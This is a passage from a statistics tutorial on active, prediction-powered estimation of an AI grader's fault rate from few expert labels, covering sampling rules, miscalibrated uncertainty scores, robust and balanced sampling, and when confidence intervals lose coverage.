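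The second score avoids this. With it, the company labels 273 easy and 227 hard answers, and the standard error is 1.05 points, almost the same as the best possible. In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès mix the score-based rule with uniform sampling, mainly to guard against wrong scores, but the mixing also reduces the problem with the first score. For the company, the halfway point between uniform sampling and the first score happens to match the oracle rule, which labels 3.125% of easy answers and 12.5% of hard ones. Instead of choosing a formula, Ma and Candès fit a smooth curve from the uncertainty score to the labelling probability.

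### Training a second model to predict the errors

When labels are numbers such as incomes, a model often gives no probability. In that case, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict |Y − f(X)|, the size of the first model's error, from the features. They motivate this by showing that if the labels were already known, the best rule would be to sample in proportion to |Y − f(X)|. The company would then choose all 500 answers from the 800 missed faults, and the standard error would be 0.46 points.

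In practice, an error model can only learn the average of |Y − f(X)| for items with given features. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, that average is about 0.8 times e for every item, so the sampling proportions are still right. For yes-or-no verdicts, the average is the error rate, and the company would again label 100 easy and 400 hard answers. It is safer to predict the squared residual and then take the square root.

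The error model also needs data that the first model did not learn from. Imagine that the grader has memorised most of a few thousand old answers and now gets 99% of them right, easy or hard. An error model fitted to those same answers would find no difference between the groups, and the company would end up sampling uniformly. (If training shrank all errors by the same factor, it would do no harm, because only the proportions matter. Unfortunately, training tends to hide the largest errors most.)

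Zrnic and Candès usually split the historical data, training the predictor on one part and the error model on the other. They also mention *cross-fitting*, which rotates the parts so that every item helps train both models, but each item's error is computed with a predictor that wasn't trained on that item. The held-out data should also resemble the pool. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), a study of how to estimate a classifier's performance, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than the baseline, but it always did better once the researchers trained their error estimates on validation data from the same distribution as the test data.

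### Asking a language model how sure it is

Someone using a language model through a commercial service may see only the text it produces. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues therefore ask the model for an answer, then ask it for the probability that the answer is correct. They prefer this to using the model's internal word probabilities, which training on human feedback can make overconfident.

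As human labels come in, the method trains a small model to predict the squared error from the stated confidence, retrains it every 50 or 100 labels, and samples items in proportion to the square root of the predicted squared error, instead of using the confidence itself as the score. The stated confidence therefore doesn't have to be accurate. A language model that states 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time is still useful, as long as it is right more often when it states 95%.

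The gains in this study were uneven. GPT-4o judged the political leaning of 2,000 news texts, and the budget was 500 human labels. For the share of left-leaning articles, the confidence-driven estimate was as precise as a human-only estimate with 30% more labels, compared with 21% more for uniform sampling with the same predictions. For right-leaning articles, the figures were 64% and 61%, a difference well within the variation between trials. These differences may not come entirely from the sampling, because the confidence-driven method also tuned the weight on the predictions and the uniform baseline did not.

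### Labels that are pure noise

Active learning and active inference both favour uncertain items, but they differ on items whose labels nobody can predict. Suppose some of the company's questions are so vague that an expert's verdict on the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A learner gains nothing from a label on such an answer, because the next verdict will be just as unpredictable. But any yes-or-no prediction is wrong half the time on these answers, so e is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the oracle rule labels them five times as often as easy answers.

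The vague answers are worth labeling even if everyone knows that each verdict is a coin toss, because the estimate does not rely on anyone knowing this. The experts might find fault with 40% of the vague answers, or 60%, and the fault rate of the whole pool depends on which it is. This share is harder to estimate because the verdicts vary. Even with 25 labels, it would have a standard error of about 10 points. If every vague answer were certain to be faulty, a handful of labels would be enough to make the company fairly confident of it.

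The mean squared residual splits neatly into the two kinds of uncertainty:

e²(x) = (f(x) − E[Y | x])² + Var(Y | x).

The first part is the gap between the prediction and the true average label for such items, which a better model could close. The second is *irreducible* noise, which no model can remove. For a vague answer that the grader calls sound, each part is 0.25. A learner should look for items where the first part is large, but the variance of an estimate depends only on the sum. Suppose the grader is wrong 32% of the time on each of two groups of answers. In one group the experts are unanimous and the errors come from the grader, while in the other the experts' verdicts are erratic. The first group is much more useful for training a better grader, but the oracle rule samples both at the same rate.

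Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) tested this difference in *Active Testing*, a paper on estimating a fixed model's loss from few labels. They compared two ways of choosing items, using a neural network that classifies images of clothing. *Mutual information*, a popular way to choose training examples, is roughly how much a label is expected to reveal about the model's parameters, so it is low when the label is effectively a coin toss. *Predictive entropy*, which counts all of the model's uncertainty about the label, gave more precise estimates of the loss, even though it was the simplest of their selection methods.

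The contrast grows as the model improves, because better training shrinks the first part of e² but not the second. A growing share of the labels should therefore go to items that training can't make predictable. With a perfect model, the oracle rule would sample in proportion to the noise alone.

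## When the model misjudges its own uncertainty

The oracle rule requires knowing where the grader errs, but in practice the company has only an uncertainty score. The grader can give wrong verdicts, and its uncertainty score can misidentify which verdicts are doubtful. Neither failure biases the estimate as long as every answer has some chance of reaching an expert, but both can make the estimate less precise.

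Wrong verdicts make the residuals large. Power tuning compensates for this after the labels are collected by giving the predictions less weight. Wrong uncertainty scores cause problems earlier, because they lead to experts being given answers that are less useful to label.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Suppose the company's scores are backwards, so that an easy answer is four times as likely to reach an expert as a hard one. With a budget of 500 labels, the probabilities are 5.9% for easy answers and 1.5% for hard ones, and the experts see about 471 easy answers and 29 hard ones. The variance is

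(0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 16 + 0.2 × 0.32 × 67)/10,000 = 4.704/10,000,

and the standard error is 2.17 points. The correct scores gave 1.05 points, and the classical estimate gives 1.79. The company could match 2.17 points with about 340 random labels and no grader at all.

Hard answers account for 91% of this variance. Each hard label counts 68 times, so each fault that the grader missed and the experts find there moves the estimate by 0.68 points. The experts find only about nine such faults. Power tuning can't help, because this grader never flags a sound answer and the best weight on its predictions is already 1.

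Gligorić and colleagues promise estimates at least as accurate as those from human labels alone when both use the same sampling rule. They acknowledge that badly chosen sampling probabilities can give worse estimates than labelling at random and ignoring the model.

### Overconfidence in the right order

Scores can do harm even when they rank the answers correctly. For example, the grader might report 99.9% confidence in its easy verdicts and 90% in its hard ones, when its true accuracies are 98% and 68%. It is overconfident about both groups but ranks them correctly. If the company samples in proportion to the reported chance of error, a hard answer is 100 times as likely as an easy one to be labelled. The experts then label about 19 easy answers and 481 hard ones, and the standard error is 2.65 points, larger than with the reversed scores.

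The model's confident errors cause the problem. Each missed fault that the experts find among the easy answers now counts 416 times and adds more than four points to the estimate. In about two out of three studies, they find none, and the estimate is then near 18.4% with an interval that is too narrow.

The problem is that the grader understated its error rates unevenly, 20-fold for easy items and about 3-fold for hard ones. Understating every error rate by a factor of ten would not change the sampling rule. The score formula also matters. With √(p(1 − p)), the same confidences give a hard-to-easy ratio of about 9.5 instead of 100, and the standard error is 1.14 points.

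### How well language models know their own errors

Good calibration does not guarantee useful scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its overall accuracy, which does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In active inference, these equal scores would lead to uniform sampling, so they would neither help nor do harm.

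In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability of being right. They scored each model by the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of books.

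Newer models have replaced these, and answering questions is a different task from grading answers. Still, the larger model of a generation consistently scored better than the smaller one, which is inconvenient for a company that wants a cheap model to grade 10,000 answers.

In a more recent study of research mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and rate its chance on each. They removed 13 after an audit and let the model attempt the other 87. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for uninformative ratings. The ratings ranked the conjectures usefully, but a ranking alone doesn't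 determine how much more often a researcher should sample one item than another.

### Mixing with a uniform rule

Zrnic and Candès protect against bad scores by blending the score-based rule with uniform sampling:

π_τ(x) = (1 − τ) · π(x) + τ · n_b/n.

The blend uses the same budget for any τ (tau) between 0 and 1. The table shows the blend's effect for the company when τ = 0.5.

| Scores | Hard-to-easy sampling ratio | Standard error, scores alone | Standard error, half uniform |
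|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 to 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Reversed | 1 to 4 | 2.17 | 1.53 |
| Overconfident | 100 to 1 | 2.65 | 1.06 |

The safeguard makes the company's estimate 0.05 points worse if the scores are right and 0.64 points better if they are backwards. It also fixes almost all of the problem with the overconfident scores, because setting a minimum probability of labeling the easy answers lowers the ratio to about 5.5 to 1.

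Mixing also limits how much bad uncertainty scores can raise the standard error. With τ = 0.5, every answer has at least a 2.5% chance of being labelled, so no label gets a weight above 40, and the standard error can't exceed 1.81 points, which is about what the classical estimate gives. In general, E[e²/π] is at most 1/τ times its value under uniform sampling. The minimum chance of being labelled also prevents bias, because an answer the grader scored at 100% confidence would otherwise never be labelled.

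When they have labelled historical data, Zrnic and Candès choose the τ that minimises the sum of (Y − f(X))²/π_τ(X) over that data. How well this works depends on how closely the historical data resembles the pool. When they label items one after another and have no such data, they set τ to 0.5.

That default may still put too much trust in the scores. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, ran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the Pew survey with several values of τ. Ignoring the scores and sampling uniformly (τ = 1) gave slightly narrower intervals than τ = 0.5. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform sampling was about as good or better. Unreliable scores are one plausible reason, but Sfyraki and Wang suspect that they are not the whole explanation. Their theory covers only rules that ignore each item's features, and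 among those a constant probability is naturally best.

### Choosing the mix: robust sampling

With a fixed τ, the compromise is the same whether the scores are good or bad. The robust method of Li and colleagues tries to measure how good the scores are and set the compromise accordingly. It has three steps.

1. Draw a *budget-preserving path* from the score-based rule to the uniform rule. This is a continuous family of rules π_ρ, with ρ (rho) running from 0 at the score-based end to 1 at the uniform end, which all spend the same budget. The linear path is the mixture above. The geometric path raises each probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results to fit the budget.
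2. Estimate the mean squared residual ê²(x) for every item, from historical data or from a *burn-in*, an initial batch of labels that counts towards the budget.
3. Try a grid of values for ρ and keep the one with the smallest estimated variance, which means the smallest average of ê²(X)/π_ρ(X) over the pool.

The geometric path shrinks all ratios together. Halfway along it, the overconfident ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1. If the company had good estimates of e², it would go about 70% of the way, reach the ideal 4 to 1, and get a standard error of 1.05 points. With the reversed scores, the best it could do is go all the way to uniform sampling and get 1.30 points, because the path ends there without correcting their order.

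If the error model in step 2 is wrong, step 3 may pick a bad rule. The worst case occurs when a company also used that model to set the original probabilities, in proportion to ê. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for the oracle rule then applies to the estimated errors, so the original rule looks optimal and step 3 always chooses ρ = 0, even if the error model is wrong.

Li and colleagues therefore add a *minimax* version, which picks the ρ with the smallest variance under the least favourable errors in ê². They let the estimates be wrong by amounts ε₁, …, εₙ whose squares sum to at most c². For a given rule, the worst such errors raise the objective from Σ ê²/π to

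Σ ê²/π + c · √(Σ 1/π²).

The added term is smallest under uniform sampling and grows quickly if any sampling probability is close to zero. When c = 0, the method relies entirely on the error model, and as c increases, it approaches uniform sampling.

Suppose the company's error model has swapped the two groups and predicts a 32% error rate on easy answers and 2% on hard ones. Each squared error is then off by 0.3, which corresponds to c = 30. With that setting, the minimax rule samples easy answers only about a quarter more often than hard ones, and the standard error is 1.39 points instead of 2.17. But if the error model had been right, the same c would have given 1.21 points instead of 1.05. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation and warn that a poor choice can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

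### What "never worse than uniform" assumes

Li and colleagues claim that robust sampling is never worse than uniform sampling. They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance no larger than at either end of the path. If the best point on the path is unique and lies strictly between the ends, the variance is smaller than at either end.

The theorem's main assumption is that the chosen ρ converges to the best ρ as the amount of data grows. This provably holds if the estimated errors converge to the true ones, the best ρ is unique, and the sampling probabilities stay above some positive floor. The theorem covers the minimax version only if the allowance for error becomes negligible as the pool grows.

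The guarantee applies only when the error model eventually becomes accurate. With the swapped error model, the result was 1.39 points, which is better than 2.17 but worse than the 1.30 from plain uniform sampling. For small samples and poor error models, the support for the method comes from experiments.

### Experiments with robust sampling

Li and colleagues compared uniform, standard active and robust sampling on existing labelled datasets, repeating each comparison 500 times. They measured effective sample size relative to uniform sampling with the same predictions, so a value below the labelling budget means that uniform sampling would have given a more precise estimate.

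On the Pew survey, the target was the approval rate for Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. With a predictor trained on little data, standard active sampling did worse than uniform sampling and its results varied much more from trial to trial. Moving along the geometric path helped even without the minimax step. A second test used an error model to set the sampling probabilities and varied the size of the burn-in. After a short burn-in, standard active sampling had a much larger variance than uniform sampling, and it beat uniform sampling only as the burn-in grew. The minimax version matched or beat both at every burn-in size, starting near the uniform rule and moving away from it as the error model improved. The geometric path did better than the two alternatives tested, one of which was the linear path.

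The pattern was the same for estimates of how income varies with age, controlling for sex, in Californian census data from 2019. Standard active sampling was very sensitive to the quality of the error model, and robust sampling outperformed both alternatives.

The three text tasks were to estimate the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on how polite a request seems, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. All three reused GPT-4o's labels and stated confidences, which Gligorić and colleagues had collected. Standard active sampling, with probabilities proportional to one minus the stated confidence, often produced wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes far better.

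Gligorić and colleagues called GPT-4o's confidences calibrated, whereas Li and colleagues describe such scores as often overconfident. Both can be true because Gligorić and colleagues meant that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, and scores can rank items correctly even when the ratios between them are wrong. An artificial test by Li and colleagues shows how much wrong ratios can reduce the efficiency of active sampling. Their error model ranked two regions of the data correctly but estimated that errors were five times as large in one as in the other, when they were only twice as large. With a budget of 1,400 labels, standard active sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, compared with 1,491 for robust sampling.

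Robust sampling may outperform standard active sampling on these tasks partly because it corrects the scoring formula. One minus the confidence has the same flaw as the score 2·min(p, 1 − p). For yes-or-no verdicts, it gives no improvement over uniform sampling even when the model is perfectly calibrated. At the halfway point of the geometric path, the sampling probabilities are proportional to the square root of one minus the confidence, which is exactly the oracle rule for a calibrated model. A comparison with square-root scores would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

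### Balanced active inference

Another way to reduce the variance is to keep the same probabilities but make the draw less erratic. With independent coin flips, a sample can by chance contain too many uncertain items or too few. In *Balanced Active Inference* (2025), Chen, Zhou and colleagues allow only samples whose weighted total of uncertainty scores matches the total for the whole pool. They draw these samples with the *cube method*, a survey sampling technique that adjusts the probabilities step by step while keeping the totals matched, then decides the few items that remain.

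Their theory is that, under regularity conditions, balancing removes the variance that comes from the model's systematic errors and leaves only the variance from irreducible noise. But balancing on a score can remove only errors that vary with that score. The score predicts the size of an error but not its direction, so the full gain would require errors that are mostly in the same direction, like those of the company's grader.

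Chen and colleagues tested the method 10,000 times on each dataset, with half the weight on uniform sampling. The table gives the average width of their 90% intervals for a mean when they labelled a tenth of the items. Each row has its own units.

| Dataset | Classical | Uniform, with predictions | Active | Balanced active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-election survey | 0.0571 | 0.0426 | 0.0403 | 0.0381 |
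| Communities | 0.0722 | 0.0516 | 0.0509 | 0.0466 |
| Concrete | 7.12 | 3.94 | 3.74 | 2.64 |
| Superconductor | 3.27 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Life | 3.08 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

In every row, balancing narrowed the interval by a larger percentage than switching from uniform to active sampling had. The two gains were almost equal on the survey, at about 5% each. On the "Life" data, balancing cut the width by a further 44%.

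Balancing does not correct wrong scores, though. The simplest kind of balancing would fix the number of answers from each group, here at 471 easy and 29 hard. If the company did this but kept its reversed scores, its standard error would fall from 2.17 to about 1.8 points. That is still no better than the classical estimate, because the experts would see as few hard answers as before.

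## What the confidence intervals guarantee, and when they fail

### The large-sample guarantee

To turn a standard error into a 95% interval, the company must estimate the standard error from its own data and assume that the estimates roughly follow a bell curve. Either step can fail even when the estimate is unbiased.

Write Δ for one item's contribution to the active estimate, f(X) + (Y − f(X)) · ξ/π(X). The estimate θ̂ is the average of n such contributions, and Zrnic and Candès use the interval

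θ̂ ± z · σ̂/√n,

where σ̂² is the observed variance of the n contributions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the company fixes its model and sampling rule in advance, the central limit theorem applies: the average of many independent contributions with finite variance approaches a bell curve. Zrnic and Candès prove that coverage then tends to the nominal level as the pool grows, for any model. They assume that the items are independent draws from the population. The company may scale the rule to fit its budget, as long as the scaling factor settles down as the pool grows, which is easy to arrange if the labels stay a fixed share of the pool. (If the model or rule changes during the study, a martingale version of the theorem replaces this one.)

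For a fixed rule, the estimate is exactly unbiased however many labels are collected. The interval's coverage is only approximate, and how accurate it is depends on how many of the model's errors the experts find. Under the best rule, the company's experts find about 80 missed faults among the hard answers but only about 5 among the easy ones. Each of those 5 has a weight of 32, and together they contribute 46% of σ̂². If the experts happen to find 2 missed faults among the easy answers instead of 5, the estimate is 19.0% and its standard error is 0.90 points. If they find 10, the estimate is 21.6% and its standard error is 1.27 points. Estimates that are too low therefore tend to have intervals that are too narrow. The effect is small here, and a standard second-order approximation gives coverage of about 94%.

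Wu and colleagues also found that the variance estimate for their own method was sometimes too small when the labeling budget was low. They added a correction that is never negative and shrinks toward zero as more labels are collected.

### The pool or the population behind it

The variance formula has one term for differences between items, Var(Y)/n, and one for uncollected labels. The interval should include Var(Y)/n only if the target is the fault rate in the wider population. If the company only needs the fault rate for these 10,000 answers, perhaps because it has to compensate the customers who received them, the pool is fixed and Var(Y)/n is left out.

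With 500 well-chosen labels, the standard error is similar for the population (1.05 points) and the pool (0.97). With 5,000 labels, covering all the hard answers and 3,000 easy ones, it is 0.43 points for the population and 0.16 for the pool.

Wu and colleagues start with an interval for the pool. When the target is the population, they add the missing term, which depends on Var(Y). For yes-or-no labels, they can estimate Var(Y) as θ̂(1 − θ̂) without extra labels.

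The population interval is too wide for the pool, and with the company's 500 labels it would cover the pool's fault rate about 97% of the time. Using the pool interval for the population gives an interval that is too narrow, increasingly so as the budget grows. In their coverage experiments, Zrnic and Candès kept the same items in every trial and varied only the labelling decisions (and, in the sequential tests, the order of the items), so their results do not directly test coverage for a wider population.

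### Rare faults that the model passes with confidence

Suppose the company also wants to know how many of its 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the true number is 20, or 0.20%. The grader flags 5 of them and makes no false alarms, but it rates the other 15 safe with such high confidence that each has only a 1% chance of being sent to an expert.

The chance that the experts see none of the 15 is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. Every residual they observe is then zero. The estimate is 0.05%, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.09%, well below the true value. The company could not detect the problem from the data, because a grader with no errors would have produced the same kind of result.

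In most of the remaining studies, the experts find exactly one of the 15. It counts 100 times and raises the estimate to 1.05%, with an interval from −0.9% to 3.0%. That interval contains the true value but is too wide to be very informative. The estimate is unbiased, since it averages exactly 0.20% over all studies, but its nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only 14% of them.

Uniform sampling does better here, but 46% of studies with 500 random labels would still miss all 15 dangerous answers, because each answer has only a 5% chance of being labelled. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require raising each answer's chance to 18%, which takes 1,800 labels under uniform sampling.

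If the company finds no missed faults, it can still report an upper limit on how many there are. If every answer had at least a 1% chance of being labelled, 298 missed faults would all go unseen in up to 5% of studies, so the 95% upper limit is 298. If every answer had at least a 5% chance, the limit is 58.

### The credit-card fraud test

Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They estimated the share of fraud among 142,404 credit-card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. Their smallest budget was 2.5% of the pool, or about 3,560 labels. At that budget, they ran each method 1,000 times with nominal 95% intervals.

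| Method | Choice of labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-active inference | Guided by uncertainty | 64.6% |
| Sequential active inference | Guided by uncertainty | 82.0% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Guided by uncertainty | 63.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | Uniform | 92.1% |
| Uniform sampling without predictions | Uniform | 92.1% |

All three guided methods already gave half their weight to uniform sampling, but this was not enough. The initial model rated 39 of the 223 frauds as less than 1% likely to be fraudulent. In sequential active inference, the uniform half guarantees each transaction a roughly 1.25% chance of being labeled. If all 39 had only that chance, about 61% of studies would label none of them.

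Wu and colleagues suspect that these frauds caused the failure. Finding one raises both the estimate and its standard error, so when a study finds none, its estimate is too low and its interval too narrow. Rarity alone can also reduce coverage. Uniform sampling would find only 5.6 frauds on average, and its coverage also fell short of 95%. Wu and colleagues left this dataset out of their comparison of label savings, which is reasonable because a narrow interval is not useful if it misses the true value a third of the time. Coverage was close to nominal on their other datasets.

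### Measuring rare failures of AI systems

Developers of AI systems increasingly need to measure failures this rare or rarer. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million, they would need about 10 million random trials. Several recent papers therefore use *importance sampling*, which samples failures more often and gives them less weight in the estimate to compensate. It applies the same inverse weighting to inputs or outputs that the researcher generates.

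Active sampling can work very well when failures are concentrated and the researcher knows where. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns from early failures which values to sample more often, while keeping 10% to 50% of the sampling uniform. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many trials to produce an equally narrow 99% interval. Most gains were far smaller, often between one and five times, and the method gained almost nothing on a problem where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out.

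Kim and colleagues reported only settings whose coverage came within one percentage point of 99%. They could check coverage because they had already run the models on all the inputs, but someone measuring an unknown failure rate can't do this. When a million uniform draws produced no failures, they reported the exact binomial upper limit of 0.00053% instead of an interval of zero width.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same answer for harmful outputs as 10,000 ordinary ones on most StrongREJECT benchmark requests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how the approach can fail. They studied the insecure code that a language model still writes after being trained not to. To see more failures, they reversed the change training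 had made to the model's output probabilities and went further in that direction until failures were common. They then sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results.

This worked for short expressions, where a failure takes one form. Longer functions can fail in several ways, and the altered model rarely produced some of these kinds of failure. On one such task, the true failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000, but the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of that rate, with an interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. On another, a single heavily weighted failure pushed the estimate to 11 times the true rate. Reichherzer and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling the observed batch, which cannot produce a kind of failure missing from the batch.

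Their alternative is to measure how quickly the failure rate changes as they push the model in this direction, then extrapolate back to the rare rate. On the same two tasks, this gave estimates of 1.31 and 0.86 times the true rate, and it came within a factor of three on 37 of 41 targets. The method doesn't require seeing every kind of failure, but it assumes that the trend is smooth, and on one target its estimate was too low by a factor of eight.

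### Other ways to lose coverage

Some mistakes make an interval narrower but less likely to contain the true value. If the company never labels the easy answers and uses all 500 labels on hard ones, its standard error falls to 0.58 points, the smallest of any realistic option so far. But the estimate centres on 18.4%, and the interval contains the true value only about 22% of the time.

Experts who don't reply cause a similar bias. If they skip half of the hard answers regardless of the verdict, the company can count the replies and remove the bias by replacing 12.5% with 6.25% in the formula. The bias is harder to remove if they return verdicts on every sound hard answer but only half of the faulty ones. Adjusting for the overall reply rate of 70% then gives an estimate of about 18.2%. To correct this, the company would need to know how the verdict affects the chance of a reply, which it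 can't learn from the verdicts it has.

Labelling errors can bias the estimate. If experts get 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, the active estimate centres on 23%, which is the share of answers they would call faulty rather than the share that is faulty. Under the best rule, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, coverage falls to around 50%. Collecting more labels makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong figure. The remedy is to check some of the labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) develops such audits for datasets in which every record already has a label, using intervals that let the auditor stop at any time.

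The pool may also differ from the population. Suppose hard questions rise from 20% to 30% of the company's traffic next month, while the fault rate in each group stays the same. The overall fault rate will be 25%, and an interval around 20% from this month's pool will not contain it, however carefully the company sampled. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) names differences between the labelled and unlabelled data as an open problem for its theory.

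Items can also be less independent than they appear. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) analysed frames from news and other broadcasts, and frames from the same broadcast were strongly correlated. Treating them as independent gave intervals a third to a sixth as wide as they should have been, with coverage of 25% to 54%. Calculating the variance by broadcast restored coverage to 93% to 95% in all but one setting, which had few labelled broadcasts. The company would have the same problem if many of its answers came from the same few conversations.

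Training the predictor on the same labels later used to correct it can also reduce coverage. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), coverage fell to about 58% when a tenth of the items had labels. Cross-fitting brought it close to 95% once a fifth had labels.

Ordinary confidence intervals can be unreliable for small samples, even simple random ones. If a company labels 20 answers and finds no faults, the ordinary interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from 0% to about 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that Wilson and Bayesian intervals kept their coverage in small evaluations of language models where ordinary ones did not. However, the simple Wilson formula does not directly apply to unequally weighted labels.

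### Stopping when the interval looks good

A company that pays per label will want to check the results as they come in. If it checks ordinary 95% intervals at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. Stopping as soon as the interval excludes an unwelcome value makes the company more likely to report an interval that misses.

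Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is risky in active sampling. In the example with 15 faults that the model confidently passed, the narrow intervals come from studies that have not found any of those faults, so a company that labelled until its interval was narrow would tend to stop before finding one.

*Confidence sequences* solve the problem of repeated looks. They are intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the target at every moment of the study, so the company can stop whenever it likes. One way to build them uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the target, start with a wealth of 1 and, after each item, multiply it by

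1 + λ(Δ − m),

where the stake λ, positive or negative, depends only on earlier data. If m is the true target, Δ − m averages zero, the game is fair and the wealth has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The interval consists of every m whose wealth has never reached 20.

Zrnic and Candès point out that betting-based confidence intervals work for active estimates of a mean, with exact validity at any sample size, if labels and predictions are bounded and the labelling probabilities have a floor. If every answer has at least a 2.5% chance of being labelled, one contribution can be as large as 40, so stakes must stay below about 1/40 to keep the bettor's wealth from becoming negative. A lower floor requires smaller stakes, which slow the growth in wealth and widen the intervals.

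In the dangerous-answers example, the floor is 1%. If the experts have found no missed faults once the method has gone through the whole pool, betting that the rate is low gives an upper limit of about 3%, while the ordinary interval gives 0.09%. The 3% limit is disappointing but correct, and it agrees with the limit of 298 missed faults.

The loss of precision is smaller when errors are common. With plenty of data and well-chosen stakes, a two-sided betting interval for a fixed sample size extends about 2.7 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so it needs nearly twice as much data for the same precision. An interval that stays valid at all times must be somewhat wider still. When Zrnic and Candès tried a fixed-sample-size version on the Pew survey, active inference still beat uniform sampling and the classical estimate, but all the intervals contained the true value more often than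 required.

Methods that use only the range of the contributions can give much wider intervals. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), the confidence sequence for the average residual uses a range of 2/π_min, where π_min is the smallest labelling probability, so halving that probability doubles the interval's width. With the company's pool and a minimum labelling probability of 2.5%, even Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a fixed sample size, would give an interval extending more than 100 percentage points either side of the estimate.

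Newer methods reduce the number of labels needed for intervals that stay valid whenever the researcher stops. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the most useful combination of AI judgments and human labels as the study proceeds. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. An ordinary 95% interval from random labels needs at most about 384 for the same width, if the researcher fixes that number in advance. So the freedom to stop at any time still requires more than twice as many human labels here, even with AI judges.

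Unequal sampling may not always be worth adding. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that uniform sampling could be competitive when used with confidence intervals that stay valid whenever sampling stops.

### Deciding instead of estimating

Sometimes the company needs a decision more than an estimate. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines predictions and selective labels in a broad class of betting-style tests. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a special case to decide on updates to a language model, stopping each test as soon as the betting wealth is large enough.

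Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use bets to set a safety threshold. Suppose the company blocks answers that its grader considers risky and wants at most 10% of all answers to be both faulty and shown to users. It starts with the strictest filter setting, which blocks every answer and so has zero risk. For each looser setting, it bets that the risk is below 10%. It may adopt a setting once the wealth from the bets on that setting, and on every stricter one, has reached 20. With 95% probability, no setting it ever adopts will have a risk above 10%.

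The bets combine predicted risks with labels weighted by the inverse of their probability of being collected, so poor predictions make the filter loosen more slowly but don't make it unsafe. For given predictions and stakes, the best labelling rule under a simplified measure of wealth growth again labels each item with probability proportional to its root mean squared residual.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. The classifier gave a set of possible classes for each image, and the true class could be missing from at most 10% of these sets. The model-guided rules labelled 30% of the images on average. For the same number of labels, they produced smaller sets than labelling images at random or labelling every image. All the methods exceeded the 10% limit in fewer than 5% of trials. The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same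 distribution, so a setting that passed the test could become unsafe if users began to ask harder questions.

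## Regression coefficients, odds ratios and other targets

### Targets defined by a loss

The company may want more than an average. It might ask how the fault rate changes with the length of the question, or what correction time only 5% of answers exceed. Zrnic and Candès handle such questions by defining the target as the value θ with the smallest expected *loss*. The loss ℓ_θ(x, y) is a score for how badly θ fits an item with features x and label y, and it has to be convex, or bowl-shaped, in θ. For example:

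- ½(y − θ)² gives the mean.
- ½(y − xᵀθ)² gives the coefficients of a linear regression, where xᵀθ multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results.
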